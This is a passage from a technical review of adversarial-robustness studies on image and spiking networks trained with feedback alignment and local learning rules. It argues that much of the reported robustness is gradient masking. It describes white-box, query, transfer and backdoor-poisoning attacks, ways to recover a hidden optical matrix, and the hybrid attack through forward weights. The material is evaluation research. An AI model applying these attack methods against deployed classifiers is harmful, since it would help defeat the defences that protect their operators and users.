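Akrout used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient. BIM and MI-FGSM took ten steps. Each attack used the target network's own gradients, which for the FA network were computed with the random feedback matrices. The perturbation budget ranged from 0 to 1, the whole brightness scale.

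On MNIST, the backpropagation network's accuracy fell to about 0% as the attack budget grew, while the FA network stayed at around 97% at every budget. On CIFAR-10, both networks lost accuracy, but the FA network lost it more slowly, and the gap was clearest at budgets below 0.5.

The agreement between the three attacks adds little evidence, because all of them follow the same gradient. Carlini and colleagues advise against running many nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD.

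### Why 97% means that the attack failed

At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. About 11% of the MNIST test images show a 1, the most common digit, so no classifier can exceed about 11% accuracy against the best attack at this budget. At least 86 of the 97 percentage points therefore come from the attack's failure. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should be zero.

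A badly aimed attack should also have lowered accuracy. With a budget of 1 and pixels kept within the valid range, FGSM turns every pixel black or white, depending only on the sign of its gradient. If those signs were unrelated to the digit, the image would become random black and white dots, and accuracy would fall to chance. An accuracy of 97% suggests that the attack hardly changed the images, or changed them in a way that left the digits readable. A gradient of exactly zero would produce the same flat line, but Akrout doesn't report the size of the gradients, so the cause is unclear.

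The grey-image argument does not cover small budgets, where the FA network could in principle be robust. But Akrout ran a transfer test, and adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the FA network on both datasets. The FA network was therefore vulnerable to examples that attacks using its own gradients had failed to find.

The abstract instead emphasizes that MNIST examples made on the FA network did not fool the backpropagation network, and presents this as a second advantage of FA. A simpler explanation is that these images were barely adversarial, since they fooled neither network.

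The MNIST results show three of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had published a year earlier: a larger perturbation budget did no more damage, an attack with an unlimited budget failed, and a transfer attack was more effective than the white-box one.

### The BioTorch benchmark

Two years later, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout used their BioTorch library to test a deeper network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. Besides FA and direct feedback alignment (DFA), they included three rules whose feedback weights copy the signs of the forward weights but not their sizes. Uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF) gives all the feedback weights in a layer the same size. The other two rules use random sizes, which stay fixed in frSF and change after every update in brSF.

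The table gives the error on clean test images in per cent for two optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam.

| Rule | Error with SGD | Error with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| uSF | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| brSF | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| frSF | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| FA | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| DFA | 45.9 | 32.2 |

The white-box attacks used budgets from 0 to 0.1. Unlike the other networks, the FA and DFA networks lost hardly any accuracy. This is implausible for networks with no defence. A budget of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, at which the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only about 46% accuracy.

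Again, the attacks were less varied than they look. The paper used FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that maximises the change in the output probabilities, and another that averages several gradients (which the paper calls APGD, though it is different from AutoPGD). Averaging helps when the gradient is random, but the feedback matrices were fixed during the attack, so every gradient in the average would be the same and the attack would reduce to ordinary PGD.

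The sign-based rules help to explain the results. Networks trained with frSF and brSF kept more accuracy under white-box attack than those trained with uSF. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout point to noisier gradients, but also to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off is a weak explanation here, because the clean errors of the three rules differ by at most 1.2 points. Their backward paths differ much more. If a layer's forward weights $w$ follow a normal distribution around zero, the cosine of the angle between them and their signs is

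$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|w|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

which corresponds to 37°. Random sizes drawn evenly between zero and a maximum multiply this cosine by $\sqrt{3}/2$, giving 0.69, or 46°. In a chain of layers with independent random weights, the cosines roughly multiply. After five layers they would be 0.32 for uSF and 0.16 for the other two. The shortcut connections of a ResNet weaken this effect, but the order matches the measured one: the less accurate the backward path, the more robust the network appears.

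Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran the black-box tests on 500 images. None of the five rules did better than backpropagation under the gradient-free Square attack. So this attack damaged the FA and DFA networks without access to their weights, even though four attacks with full access had barely affected them.

### The few-pixel result

FA and the three sign-based rules did resist the other black-box attack, the few-pixel attack, better than backpropagation. This attack changes between one and five pixels by any amount, and finds them with an evolutionary search that uses only the network's outputs. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout don't include DFA in this finding.

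The few-pixel attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain the difference. Lower clean accuracy probably doesn't explain it for the sign-based rules either, since their clean accuracy was within three points of backpropagation's. The few-pixel result is therefore better evidence of a real effect than any of the white-box results.

It is compatible with the lack of any gain under Square, because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Suppose two networks each take 100 input pixels, and the absolute values of each network's gradient entries add up to 1. One pixel accounts for 0.2 of the total in the first network, while every pixel accounts for 0.01 in the second. Changing one pixel by 0.5 can move the first network's score by 0.1 but the second's by only 0.005. Changing every pixel by 0.03 can move either score by 0.03. A learning rule that spreads sensitivity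 more evenly over the image would therefore help against the few-pixel attack but not against Square.

Nobody has shown that feedback alignment does this, and the evidence for the effect itself is weak. With 500 images, each accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. The evolutionary search may also work better on some networks than on others.

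### Comparing networks of unequal accuracy

FA's higher clean error makes any comparison with backpropagation difficult. Relative accuracy loss can favour the less accurate network, and so can an attack success rate measured only on correctly classified images, because it excludes the hard images that the network already gets wrong.

Evaluators can avoid this by attacking only images that both networks classify correctly. They can also train the networks to similar accuracy, which is harder with FA on difficult tasks. On ImageNet, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout measured an error of 85.3% for FA and 30.4% for backpropagation.

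A low accuracy may also mean that the rule hardly trained the inner layers. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network that has no convolutions. The network reached 60.7% accuracy with backpropagation, 34.5% with FA and 29.7% with DFA. A control network, whose residual blocks kept their random initial weights while the input and output layers learned, reached 34.9%. Training the blocks with FA therefore did not improve accuracy over leaving them random, and training them with DFA lowered it.

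The FA network in BioTorch was about twice as accurate, so the same may not be true of it. But a control with frozen random layers would be useful in robustness experiments too. If the control resisted attacks as well as an FA network, learning in those layers could not be the reason for the robustness.

The same experiments show a possible problem for attackers who use the forward weights. In one DFA network, the internal signal grew about a millionfold during training. The final normalisation layer divides by the size of that signal, so the true gradient at the last hidden layer shrank from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not necessarily stop them. But it can cause numerical errors, which an evaluator should check for before calling such a network robust.

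### Hiding a matrix in an optical device

A secret feedback matrix would protect nothing by itself, because an attacker with the forward weights doesn't need it. In Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, the secret is instead part of the forward pass. They replaced one of the fully connected layers of a VGG-16 with an optical processing unit from the company LightOn. The device turns its input into zeros and ones, encodes them in light and scatters the light through a material. It then measures the intensity:

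$$y = |Ux|^2$$

The matrix $U$ is random and fixed by the material, and nobody needs to know its entries to use the device. Backpropagation can't pass through an unknown matrix, so the group used DFA, which trained the layer just below the device with a random projection of the output error. Backpropagation then carried that signal on to the convolutional layers, so it still trained most of the network.

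The secrecy protects against an attacker who has copied all the weights stored in software but can't measure the device. The group attacked the network using 50-step PGD with two substitute gradients. One followed the DFA path used in training, and the other replaced $U$ with a different random matrix. The optical network kept 20 to 40 points more accuracy than an ordinary VGG-16 attacked through its true gradient, with no loss of clean accuracy.

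The second substitute did no better than the first, probably because the layer above the device was trained on the outputs of $U$ and its weights are of little use with another random matrix. BPDA, an attack that substitutes a smooth approximation for a layer that is hard to differentiate, needs the approximation to resemble the original layer.

### Getting round the secret

Attackers who can query the network don't need to know $U$. Cappelli and colleagues used a simulated device to test several such attacks, with up to 15,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 8/256. The strongest, the parsimonious attack, searches over combinations of pixel changes. Against the ordinary network, it succeeded on every image in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even with $U$ secret, it succeeded against the optical network on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images.

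When the group tested the parts separately, rounding to zeros and ones mattered most against the parsimonious attack, and it worked best together with the random projection. DFA alone gave no protection against query attacks that estimate gradients, and the remaining gain didn't come from DFA or secrecy. As with spiking neurons, it's hard to tell how much of this gain is real robustness and how much comes from the attack's search getting too little feedback.

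Transfer attacks gave the best evidence that DFA changes the network itself. The group made adversarial examples on an ordinary VGG-16 and tested them on other networks, counting only images that both source and target had classified correctly. The optical network kept 15 to 45 points more accuracy than a second ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 3 to 10 points more on CIFAR-100. The gain came from the training method, since a network trained with the DFA step but without the optical layer was even more robust than one with both.

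However, adversarial examples may transfer best between networks trained in the same way. The source and the ordinary target were both trained with backpropagation, so the DFA network may simply have had different weaknesses. Cappelli and colleagues themselves suggest that attacks on features learned by backpropagation transfer poorly to DFA features. One could test for greater robustness by attacking the DFA-trained network without the optical layer through its own forward weights, since none of them are secret. Another good test would be to use examples made on a second DFA-trained network.

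An attacker with direct access to the device can also measure $U$. For a matrix with $10^4$ inputs and $10^5$ outputs, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes for a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours for 8%. The network in the white-box tests used 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Since the time grows as $MN\log N$ for $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, reaching the same errors would take roughly 12 seconds and three minutes, respectively, excluding fixed overhead.

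Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. The optical matrix meets the first condition, because changing the wavelength of the light produces a new matrix and only the classifier then needs further training, but it doesn't clearly meet the second. A test of a different kind of analog hardware also suggests caution. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes this earlier test, which ran networks on memory chips that multiply matrices electrically. The hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who didn't know about it, but much less once they could include it in the attack.

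### Adding the optical layer to robust networks

Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, added the device to nine already robust networks from RobustBench. They kept the convolutional layers, replaced the classifier and trained the new part on clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose for all nine, and it also rose when the attack was generated on the original network.

AutoAttack is a weaker test here than usual because three of its four attacks use gradients, which had to pass through a substitute for the hidden matrix. Square uses no gradients, but the gain under Square did not come from the defence, since retraining the ordinary classifier on clean images, without the optical layer or DFA, produced the same gain. The group couldn't explain this gain.

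They also simulated an attacker who knows part of the matrix. Accuracy under attack fell sharply once the attacker knew more than a fairly modest amount of it. Existing recovery methods did not reach that level, because they look for a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs, which may differ from the true one. When the attacker used a matrix recovered this way, the defended network remained more accurate than the original. But an attacker could avoid $U$ altogether by training an ordinary classifier on the same convolutional layers and using it to craft transfer attacks. This classifier would be more similar to the defended network than the original network was, especially if it was trained on the defended network's predictions.

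In the BioTorch paper, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout cite Akrout's 2019 result as evidence that alignment methods can increase robustness. In the *ROPUST* paper, published the same year as BioTorch, Cappelli and colleagues instead cite it as evidence that gradients computed without the forward weights make poor attacks, so they avoid using DFA gradients.

### Later tests

In *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025) avoided most of the accuracy gap by using uSF, frSF or brSF to fine-tune networks already trained with backpropagation. Under two white-box attacks, FGSM and five-step PGD, these networks kept up to 72 points more accuracy than ones fine-tuned with backpropagation. Under Boundary and HopSkipJump, two black-box attacks that use only the predicted label, no method had a consistent advantage. Berriche and colleagues attribute the white-box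 advantage to approximate gradients that obstruct the attack, but still describe the networks as more robust.

The black-box comparison is imprecise. Nearly all the accuracies in the tables are multiples of 1/32, apart from rounding, which suggests that each came from a single batch of 32 images, although the paper mentions 5,000. If so, one image changes accuracy by about three points. The results also differ so much between two similar rules, frSF and uSF, that it is hard to draw any conclusion about sign-based feedback. Under the Boundary attack, for example, a ResNet-18 on the MS COCO dataset kept 65.6% accuracy after fine-tuning with frSF and 18.7% with uSF, compared with 68.7% with backpropagation.

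Berriche and colleagues call for attacks designed for these learning rules. Lin and Sengupta tested one such attack in the same year and found that attacking through the forward weights also removes much of the apparent robustness of non-spiking networks trained with FA, DFA and local errors.

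## A comparison of BPTT, e-prop and DECOLLE

Feedback alignment still passes an error signal back from the output. Some learning rules for spiking networks are more local, and in 2024 Lin and colleagues made an early direct comparison of such rules under attack. They trained networks with BPTT; with e-prop, which sends the output error straight to each layer; and with DECOLLE, which trains each layer on its own loss. They concluded that local rules and recurrent connections both make spiking networks more robust to gradient-based attacks.

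### Networks and attack

The robustness tests used N-MNIST, the event-camera version of MNIST. Every network had two fully connected hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons. Each rule trained a feedforward version and a recurrent one, in which neurons also receive the previous step's spikes from their own layer:

$$I[t] = a\,I[t-1] + W X[t] + V S[t-1]$$

$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + I[t] - \theta\,S[t-1]$$

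Here $V$ contains the recurrent weights, which the feedforward networks lack. These neurons also have a synaptic current $I$, which decays by a factor $a$ at each step and prolongs the effect of every input.

The attack was FGSM, using the conversion-based method of Sharmin and colleagues, which copies the spiking network's weights into a non-spiking network and computes the gradient there. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. These are much smaller than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, but small changes build up over time in these neurons. With the BPTT network's settings ($a = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.5$), a constant input can raise the potential to 20 times the input. An N-MNIST frame has 2,312 entries. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, changing every entry by 0.005 shifts a neuron's input by about 0.12 per step and its potential by up to 2.3,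 more than twice the threshold of 0.9.

An event camera can't output 0.005 of an event, and Lin and colleagues don't explain how they applied these budgets to event data. The results therefore measure the networks' sensitivity to small numerical changes more than the risk from a realistic attacker.

### Accuracy under FGSM

The table gives accuracy in per cent at each budget.

| Budget | Feedforward BPTT | Feedforward e-prop | Feedforward DECOLLE | Recurrent BPTT | Recurrent e-prop | Recurrent DECOLLE |
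|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 97.12 | 96.80 | 93.61 | 97.77 | 96.44 | 90.52 |
| 0.001 | 83.82 | 89.90 | 83.48 | 94.66 | 93.04 | 86.76 |
| 0.005 | 16.78 | 41.27 | 45.11 | 80.76 | 78.28 | 84.14 |
| 0.01 | 4.34 | 12.33 | 28.57 | 58.73 | 60.57 | 72.81 |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | 3.27 | 21.29 | 27.69 | 35.07 | 47.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 2.87 | 17.79 | 18.55 | 18.25 | 23.75 |

At a budget of 0.005, recurrence made more difference than locality. Switching the feedforward network from BPTT to DECOLLE raised its accuracy by 28 points, while adding recurrence raised accuracy by 64 points with BPTT, 37 with e-prop and 39 with DECOLLE. The three recurrent networks were within 6 points of each other, and the least accurate was 33 points ahead of the best feedforward network. Recurrence didn't make more difference at a budget of 0.05, where it added only 6 points to DECOLLE, while the feedforward DECOLLE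 network was 17 points ahead of the feedforward BPTT network.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the budget. At 0.001, the recurrent networks ranked in order of their clean accuracy, with DECOLLE last. From 0.005 upwards, DECOLLE led in both the feedforward and the recurrent networks. At 0.005, e-prop was well ahead of BPTT in the feedforward networks but slightly behind it in the recurrent ones. In the recurrent networks, e-prop was ahead of BPTT at 0.01 and 0.02, and the two were almost level at 0.05. Lin and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs for these figures, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

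The published version (IEEE Access, 2025) has the same accuracies under attack. Lin and colleagues swapped e-prop's two clean accuracies, which differ by less than half a percentage point. They also added tests on DVS Gesture, some with convolutional networks, but measured only clean accuracy in these tests.

### The backdoor test

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training examples of one class and labels them as another. If the attack works, the network later gives this wrong label whenever the trigger is present. Lin and colleagues altered four pixels at every time step and averaged the results over five random pairs of classes.

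This test uses no gradient to craft the trigger, so a misleading gradient can't protect the network. The figures in the table are from the published version and give the percentage of source-class examples that the network assigned to the attacker's target class.

| Network | 10% poisoned | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward** | | | | | |
| BPTT | 4.80 | 33.54 | 43.76 | 66.06 | 78.19 |
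| e-prop | 1.93 | 33.35 | 46.94 | 75.09 | 96.95 |
| DECOLLE | 4.66 | 30.04 | 48.31 | 76.77 | 90.80 |
| **Recurrent** | | | | | |
| BPTT | 2.64 | 22.03 | 43.78 | 62.24 | 90.73 |
| e-prop | 0.45 | 17.65 | 44.56 | 74.15 | 93.15 |
| DECOLLE | 0.86 | 23.75 | 74.10 | 88.96 | 91.02 |

The local rules had no consistent advantage. E-prop did best at 10% poisoning, but from 50% upwards BPTT had the lowest attack success rate in both versions. Recurrence helped all three rules at 10% and 30%, but the benefit mostly disappeared at higher rates. The preprint had higher attack success rates for the recurrent DECOLLE network, 27.75% instead of 23.75% at 30% poisoning and 88.49% instead of 74.10% at 50%. It was the most vulnerable recurrent network at both poisoning rates, before and after the correction.

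It is doubtful that the networks learned the trigger. The success rate roughly follows the poison rate from 30% upwards. A network that ignored the trigger, and learned only that many examples of one class carry another label, could produce a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the networks also assign the target label to clean examples of the source class, which is needed to rule this out.

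A stronger backdoor is possible on the same data. In *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a spiking VGG-11 on N-MNIST with BPTT and used a 2×2-pixel trigger. The attack was near-perfect with only 1% of the training set poisoned. In the test by Lin and colleagues, the poison rate must refer to the source class, since one class makes up only about a tenth of the data. Poisoning 10% of that class therefore affects about as many examples as poisoning 1% of the whole set, but their attack succeeded less than 5% of the time at that rate.

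The two attacks differ. The VGG-11 is a larger, convolutional network, and Jin and colleagues don't restrict the poisoned examples to one source class, which makes the trigger a clearer clue to the label. They didn't test local rules, so it remains unknown whether e-prop or DECOLLE would resist such an effective backdoor.

### Layer-wise losses as an explanation

Lin and colleagues attribute DECOLLE's robustness under FGSM to its separate loss for each layer. They argue that networks trained with a global loss are vulnerable to globally calculated gradients, and note that local rules lose their advantage in the backdoor test, which doesn't use such gradients.

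The conversion-based attack uses a global gradient even against DECOLLE networks, which are trained without one. Any protection from layer-wise losses must therefore come from weights that make the network's output less sensitive to the input.

The e-prop results also suggest that layer-wise losses could account for most of DECOLLE's advantage over BPTT at larger budgets, but probably not at a budget of 0.005. E-prop trains all layers on the output error, without layer-wise losses, yet at 0.005 its feedforward network had a 24-point advantage over BPTT, compared with 28 points for DECOLLE. At 0.01 the advantages were 8 points for e-prop and 24 for DECOLLE, and at 0.02 they were 2 and 20.

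Even at larger budgets, DECOLLE's apparent robustness may be due to a weak attack. The feedforward BPTT network's accuracy fell to 0.73%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the attack pushed nearly every example towards a wrong answer. DECOLLE's accuracy fell only from 28.57% to 17.79% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy could level off like this if the attack took a single step along a poor gradient, because a longer step in a bad direction doesn't necessarily lower accuracy further. An attack that recomputed the gradient along the way might have done much more damage.

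The backdoor result isn't conclusive either, because a network could be good at learning to associate a trigger with a label but bad at resisting a small change at test time, or the reverse.

One measurement does give weak evidence of a real difference. Lin and colleagues calculated Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weights, and found that the first layer's share of the total dropped sharply as the rules became more local. Gradients for the first layer's weights and for the input both depend on the error signal that reaches that layer, so a smaller share could mean that the output depends less on the input. However, the measure only compares layers within one network. They also don't specify whether DECOLLE's gradients came from the final output or from each layer's own loss.

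### How well the copy fits each network

The non-spiking copy uses the same activation regardless of the spiking neurons' parameters, which differed greatly between the three rules. Lin and colleagues tuned the decay rates and thresholds separately for each rule to get the best clean accuracy. The last column shows how a feedforward neuron with these settings responds to a constant input of 0.01.

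| Rule | Current decay | Potential decay | Threshold | Eventual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | never fires |
| e-prop | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.2 | fires at every step |
| DECOLLE | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.0 | fires every three or four steps |

A ReLU neuron outputs 0.01 in all three cases. The weights will have adapted to the neurons during training, so the table can't show which copy is least accurate. But there is no reason to expect the errors to be equal, and a worse copy would make a network look more robust. Measuring each copy's accuracy on clean data would be a simple check, because a copy that can't recognise digits is unlikely to give useful gradients.

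Ding and colleagues found that the conversion-based attack can be far weaker than one that uses a surrogate gradient. Lin and colleagues did not use surrogate-gradient attacks, iterative attacks, query-based attacks (which need no gradients), or attacks that add, delete or move whole spikes.

The different settings could also affect robustness directly. E-prop and DECOLLE used much less leak than BPTT. Bu and colleagues found that less leak made networks harder to attack, but other experiments showed the opposite. A fair test of the learning rules would use the same neurons for all of them, even if that lowered clean accuracy.

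### Is recurrence really protective?

The copy is also a problem for recurrent networks, because it processes one time-averaged input in a single pass and has no previous step to supply recurrent spikes. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they handled the recurrent weights. If they omitted these weights, the attack used the gradient of a different network.

An attack that ignores recurrent weights can make a network look more robust than it is, as the earlier example with two pixels and two linear hidden neurons shows. Without recurrence, the gradient of the score is (1.5, −0.5). If the second hidden neuron also feeds the first with a recurrent weight of 0.8, the gradient for a constant input becomes (1.1, 0.3), so its second component changes sign. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who knows this can lower the score by 0.14. An attacker who ignores the recurrent weight lowers the score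 by only 0.08.

Training settings also differed between the recurrent and feedforward networks. For BPTT, the recurrent network had a learning rate 100 times higher and a batch size of 256 instead of 16. For DECOLLE, the recurrent network's learning rate was 100 times lower. The e-prop networks had almost identical settings, with batch sizes of four and five, and recurrence still added 37 points at a budget of 0.005. Training settings therefore can't explain the whole effect, but recurrent weights missing from the copy could.

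As further support for recurrence, Lin and colleagues used centered kernel alignment to compare each layer's responses to clean and attacked inputs. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the third layer's similarity was higher in the recurrent network by 0.61 with BPTT, 0.43 with e-prop and 0.30 with DECOLLE. But the attacked inputs came from the same FGSM attack, and if that attack was weaker on recurrent networks, their layers' responses would change less for that reason alone.

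The same measure shows that the rules learn different features. Similarity between the feedforward BPTT and DECOLLE networks fell from 0.53 in the first layer to 0.14 in the third. This difference doesn't necessarily make either network's features harder to disturb.

A more controlled experiment found that recurrence and weaker leak both reduced robustness. In *Understanding the Functional Roles of Modelling Components in Spiking Neural Networks*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained N-MNIST networks with BPTT, changing one component at a time and keeping the training settings fixed. They based their attack on the spike-compatible method of Liang and colleagues and compared how large a perturbation it needed to succeed every time.

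Yin and colleagues also deleted events at random, a test that doesn't depend on gradients. Accuracy fell from 94.75% to 85.67% without recurrence and from 96.21% to 82.81% with it. These results make it unsafe to assume that recurrence is a general defence, but they don't directly contradict those of Lin and colleagues, because random deletion is much milder than a deliberate attack and these networks had a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and no synaptic current.

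In 2025, Lin and Sengupta replaced the non-spiking copy with a spiking one and attributed much of the apparent robustness of local rules to misleading gradients.

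## The hybrid attack on locally trained spiking networks

Lin and Sengupta tested how much of locally trained networks' robustness comes from the attacker using the wrong gradient. They trained networks of the same design with backpropagation (BP, which for spiking networks means BPTT), feedback alignment (FA), direct feedback alignment (DFA) and local error (LE). They attacked each network first through the backward path that had trained it, and then through its forward weights.

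The earlier study by Lin and colleagues used only fully connected layers. The 2025 networks are feedforward spiking, recurrent spiking and non-spiking versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | MNIST, feedforward | MNIST, recurrent | MNIST, non-spiking | CIFAR-10, feedforward | CIFAR-10, recurrent | CIFAR-10, non-spiking |
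|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 99.31 | 99.45 | 99.30 | 74.50 | 76.59 | 74.41 |
| FA | 99.08 | 99.15 | 99.03 | 71.16 | 73.23 | 71.12 |
| DFA | 98.27 | 99.11 | 98.23 | 68.20 | 70.09 | 68.34 |
| LE | 97.94 | 98.61 | 98.19 | 63.20 | 64.65 | 64.61 |

Accuracy falls as the learning rule becomes more local. The differences are small on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the feedforward LE network is 11 points behind BP. The latest version of the paper also includes DVS Gesture, a dataset of event-camera recordings of hand gestures.

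Lin and Sengupta tuned the settings separately for each rule, as in the 2024 study, but this time every network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 has a threshold of 0.9. The decay and the number of time steps still vary. On CIFAR-10, the feedforward BP network has a decay of 0.5 and runs for five steps, while the LE network has a decay of 0.9 and runs for 11. The comparison is cleanest among the recurrent MNIST networks trained with BP, FA and LE, which differ only in the learning rule because they share a decay, number of steps, learning rate and batch size.

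### Attacks through the training path

The first attacks came in two forms. A time-based attack passes the error back to the pixels through the layers and time steps, along the same path the training rule uses. A rate-based attack passes the error back through average firing rates, as BPTR does. Each form has a version for each of the four rules. The two BP versions use the forward weights, and the other six use fixed random matrices.

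Under FGSM, the networks trained with FA, DFA and LE lost less accuracy than the BP networks, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This held for both the time-based and rate-based attacks, but getting the same result from both is weak evidence of real robustness, because both send the error through the same kind of random matrix and so have the same fault.

### Replacing one layer at a time

To test whether the random matrices were responsible, Lin and Sengupta replaced the transposed weights in the gradient calculation with random matrices, one layer at a time. FGSM became much less effective.

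As long as the network's forward weights stay the same, any drop in the attack's success must come from the attacker's gradient.

A rough calculation shows how much replacing one matrix can distort the error signal. Two unrelated directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. One of the fully connected layers in the CIFAR-10 network has 1,000 neurons, so the cosine is about 0.03 and the angle about 88°. If the forward weights have never adapted to the random matrix, one replacement is therefore enough to make the error signal that reaches the layers below almost perpendicular to the correct one.

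Against a network trained with FA, the attacker should lose less at each layer except the first, whose weights never align with the feedback. Restoring the true weights of such a network one layer at a time would reverse the experiment and show how much of the masking comes from each layer.

### The hybrid attack

The remedy is to keep the network and discard its backward path. Lin and Sengupta call this the hybrid attack. It works as follows:

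1. Build a spiking network with the same layers as the target, but with ordinary backpropagation as its backward pass.
2. Copy the target's weights into it.
3. Run an image through the copy and compute the loss on the true label.
4. Pass the error back to the pixels through the copied forward weights, using a surrogate gradient for the spikes.
5. Use this gradient in FGSM, or recompute it at each step of PGD.
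6. Show the altered image to the target.

If the copy has the same weights and neurons as the target, the hybrid attack is an ordinary white-box attack that uses the forward-weight gradient. Lin and Sengupta explain it as a case of transfer, but such a copy gives the same output as the target for every image, so the two are one network with two different backward passes.

The attacker's neurons do have to match those of the target network. With a constant input of 0.2, a neuron with a decay of 0.9 builds up towards a potential of 2 and fires, while one with a decay of 0.5 never gets beyond 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the DFA network has a decay of 0.9 and the BP network has a decay of 0.5, so an attacker who copied the DFA network's weights into the BP network's neurons would be attacking a network that fires much less than the target.

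Any white-box attacker can run the hybrid attack, because it requires no training or queries, only the weights and neuron settings. The device that runs the network doesn't need to be able to compute the attack's gradient. A neuromorphic chip might contain only the circuits for a local rule, but an attacker who has read out its weights can compute the gradient on an ordinary computer, much as Büchel and colleagues computed their attacks on the Speck2b chip in simulation.

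The hybrid attack also improves on the conversion-based attack of the 2024 study, which replaced the spiking neurons with ReLUs on both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found that replacing components on both passes was many times less effective than doing so only on the backward pass, or completely ineffective, depending on the defence. The hybrid attack keeps real spikes on the forward pass, and its copy can include the recurrent weights.

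### How much of the robustness was masking

With FGSM, the hybrid attack was the strongest of the three on locally trained networks. It used the time-based gradient because this worked better than the rate-based one once the copy had a global backward pass. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in their re-evaluation that rate-based attacks were weaker than those using the training surrogate.

The best evidence in the study comes from comparing two attacks on the same network. For an FA network, the weights, clean accuracy, decay and number of steps are the same under the hybrid and time-based attacks, and only the gradient differs. The extra accuracy that the hybrid attack removes therefore never reflected real robustness. This also holds for DFA and LE, and differences between the networks' settings cannot explain the result.

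The hybrid attack and the time-based attack are the same for a BP network, because its training path already uses the forward weights. The test of whether local learning gives real protection is therefore to compare the local networks' losses under the hybrid attack with the BP network's loss under the time-based attack.

Lin and Sengupta don't say whether FA, DFA and LE still lose less accuracy than BP under the hybrid attack. They present the losses under attack only as charts, and discuss the learning rules together across all the attacks. They report that local rules consistently lose less accuracy than BP, and in the latest version they call this an artefact. The study therefore shows that the usual attacks exaggerate the robustness of locally trained networks, but not that their advantage over BP disappears under the hybrid attack.

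### When a smaller loss is not an advantage

Even a smaller loss under the hybrid attack wouldn't settle the question, because Lin and Sengupta measure loss relative to clean accuracy. Let $A$ be a network's clean accuracy and $L$ its relative loss, so that its accuracy under attack is $A(1-L)$. A locally trained network is more accurate than the BP network under attack only if

$$L_{\text{local}} < 1 - \frac{A_{\text{BP}}}{A_{\text{local}}}\,(1 - L_{\text{BP}})$$

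The table applies this to the feedforward CIFAR-10 networks. Each entry is the relative loss, in per cent, at which the local network would match the BP network's accuracy under attack.

| Loss of the BP network | FA | DFA | LE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| 80 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

An LE network that lost 10% would look twice as robust as a BP network that lost 20%, but it would still be less accurate under attack. Absolute accuracy has the opposite bias because it counts mistakes that the LE network makes even without an attack. A fairer test would use only images that both networks classify correctly without an attack.

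On MNIST the correction is at most 1.4 points, so the relative losses there are much easier to interpret. The advantage of local learning was larger on CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracies differ most, so some of that pattern could come from the measure itself. The recurrent MNIST networks would be the best place to look for a real effect of the learning rule, because they have nearly equal accuracy and matching settings.

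Lin and Sengupta used attack budgets from 16/255 to 96/255 on MNIST and from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The largest MNIST budget is about 0.38, well above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to make an undefended network misclassify most digits. An attack strong enough to defeat every network hides any differences between the learning rules, whatever their cause, so the smaller budgets are more informative.

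### Recurrent networks

Recurrent spiking networks generally lost less accuracy than feedforward ones under the hybrid attack, except with FA on CIFAR-10. In the 2024 study, such an advantage could have arisen because the copy may have lacked the recurrent weights. That explanation does not apply if the copy has all of the target's weights.

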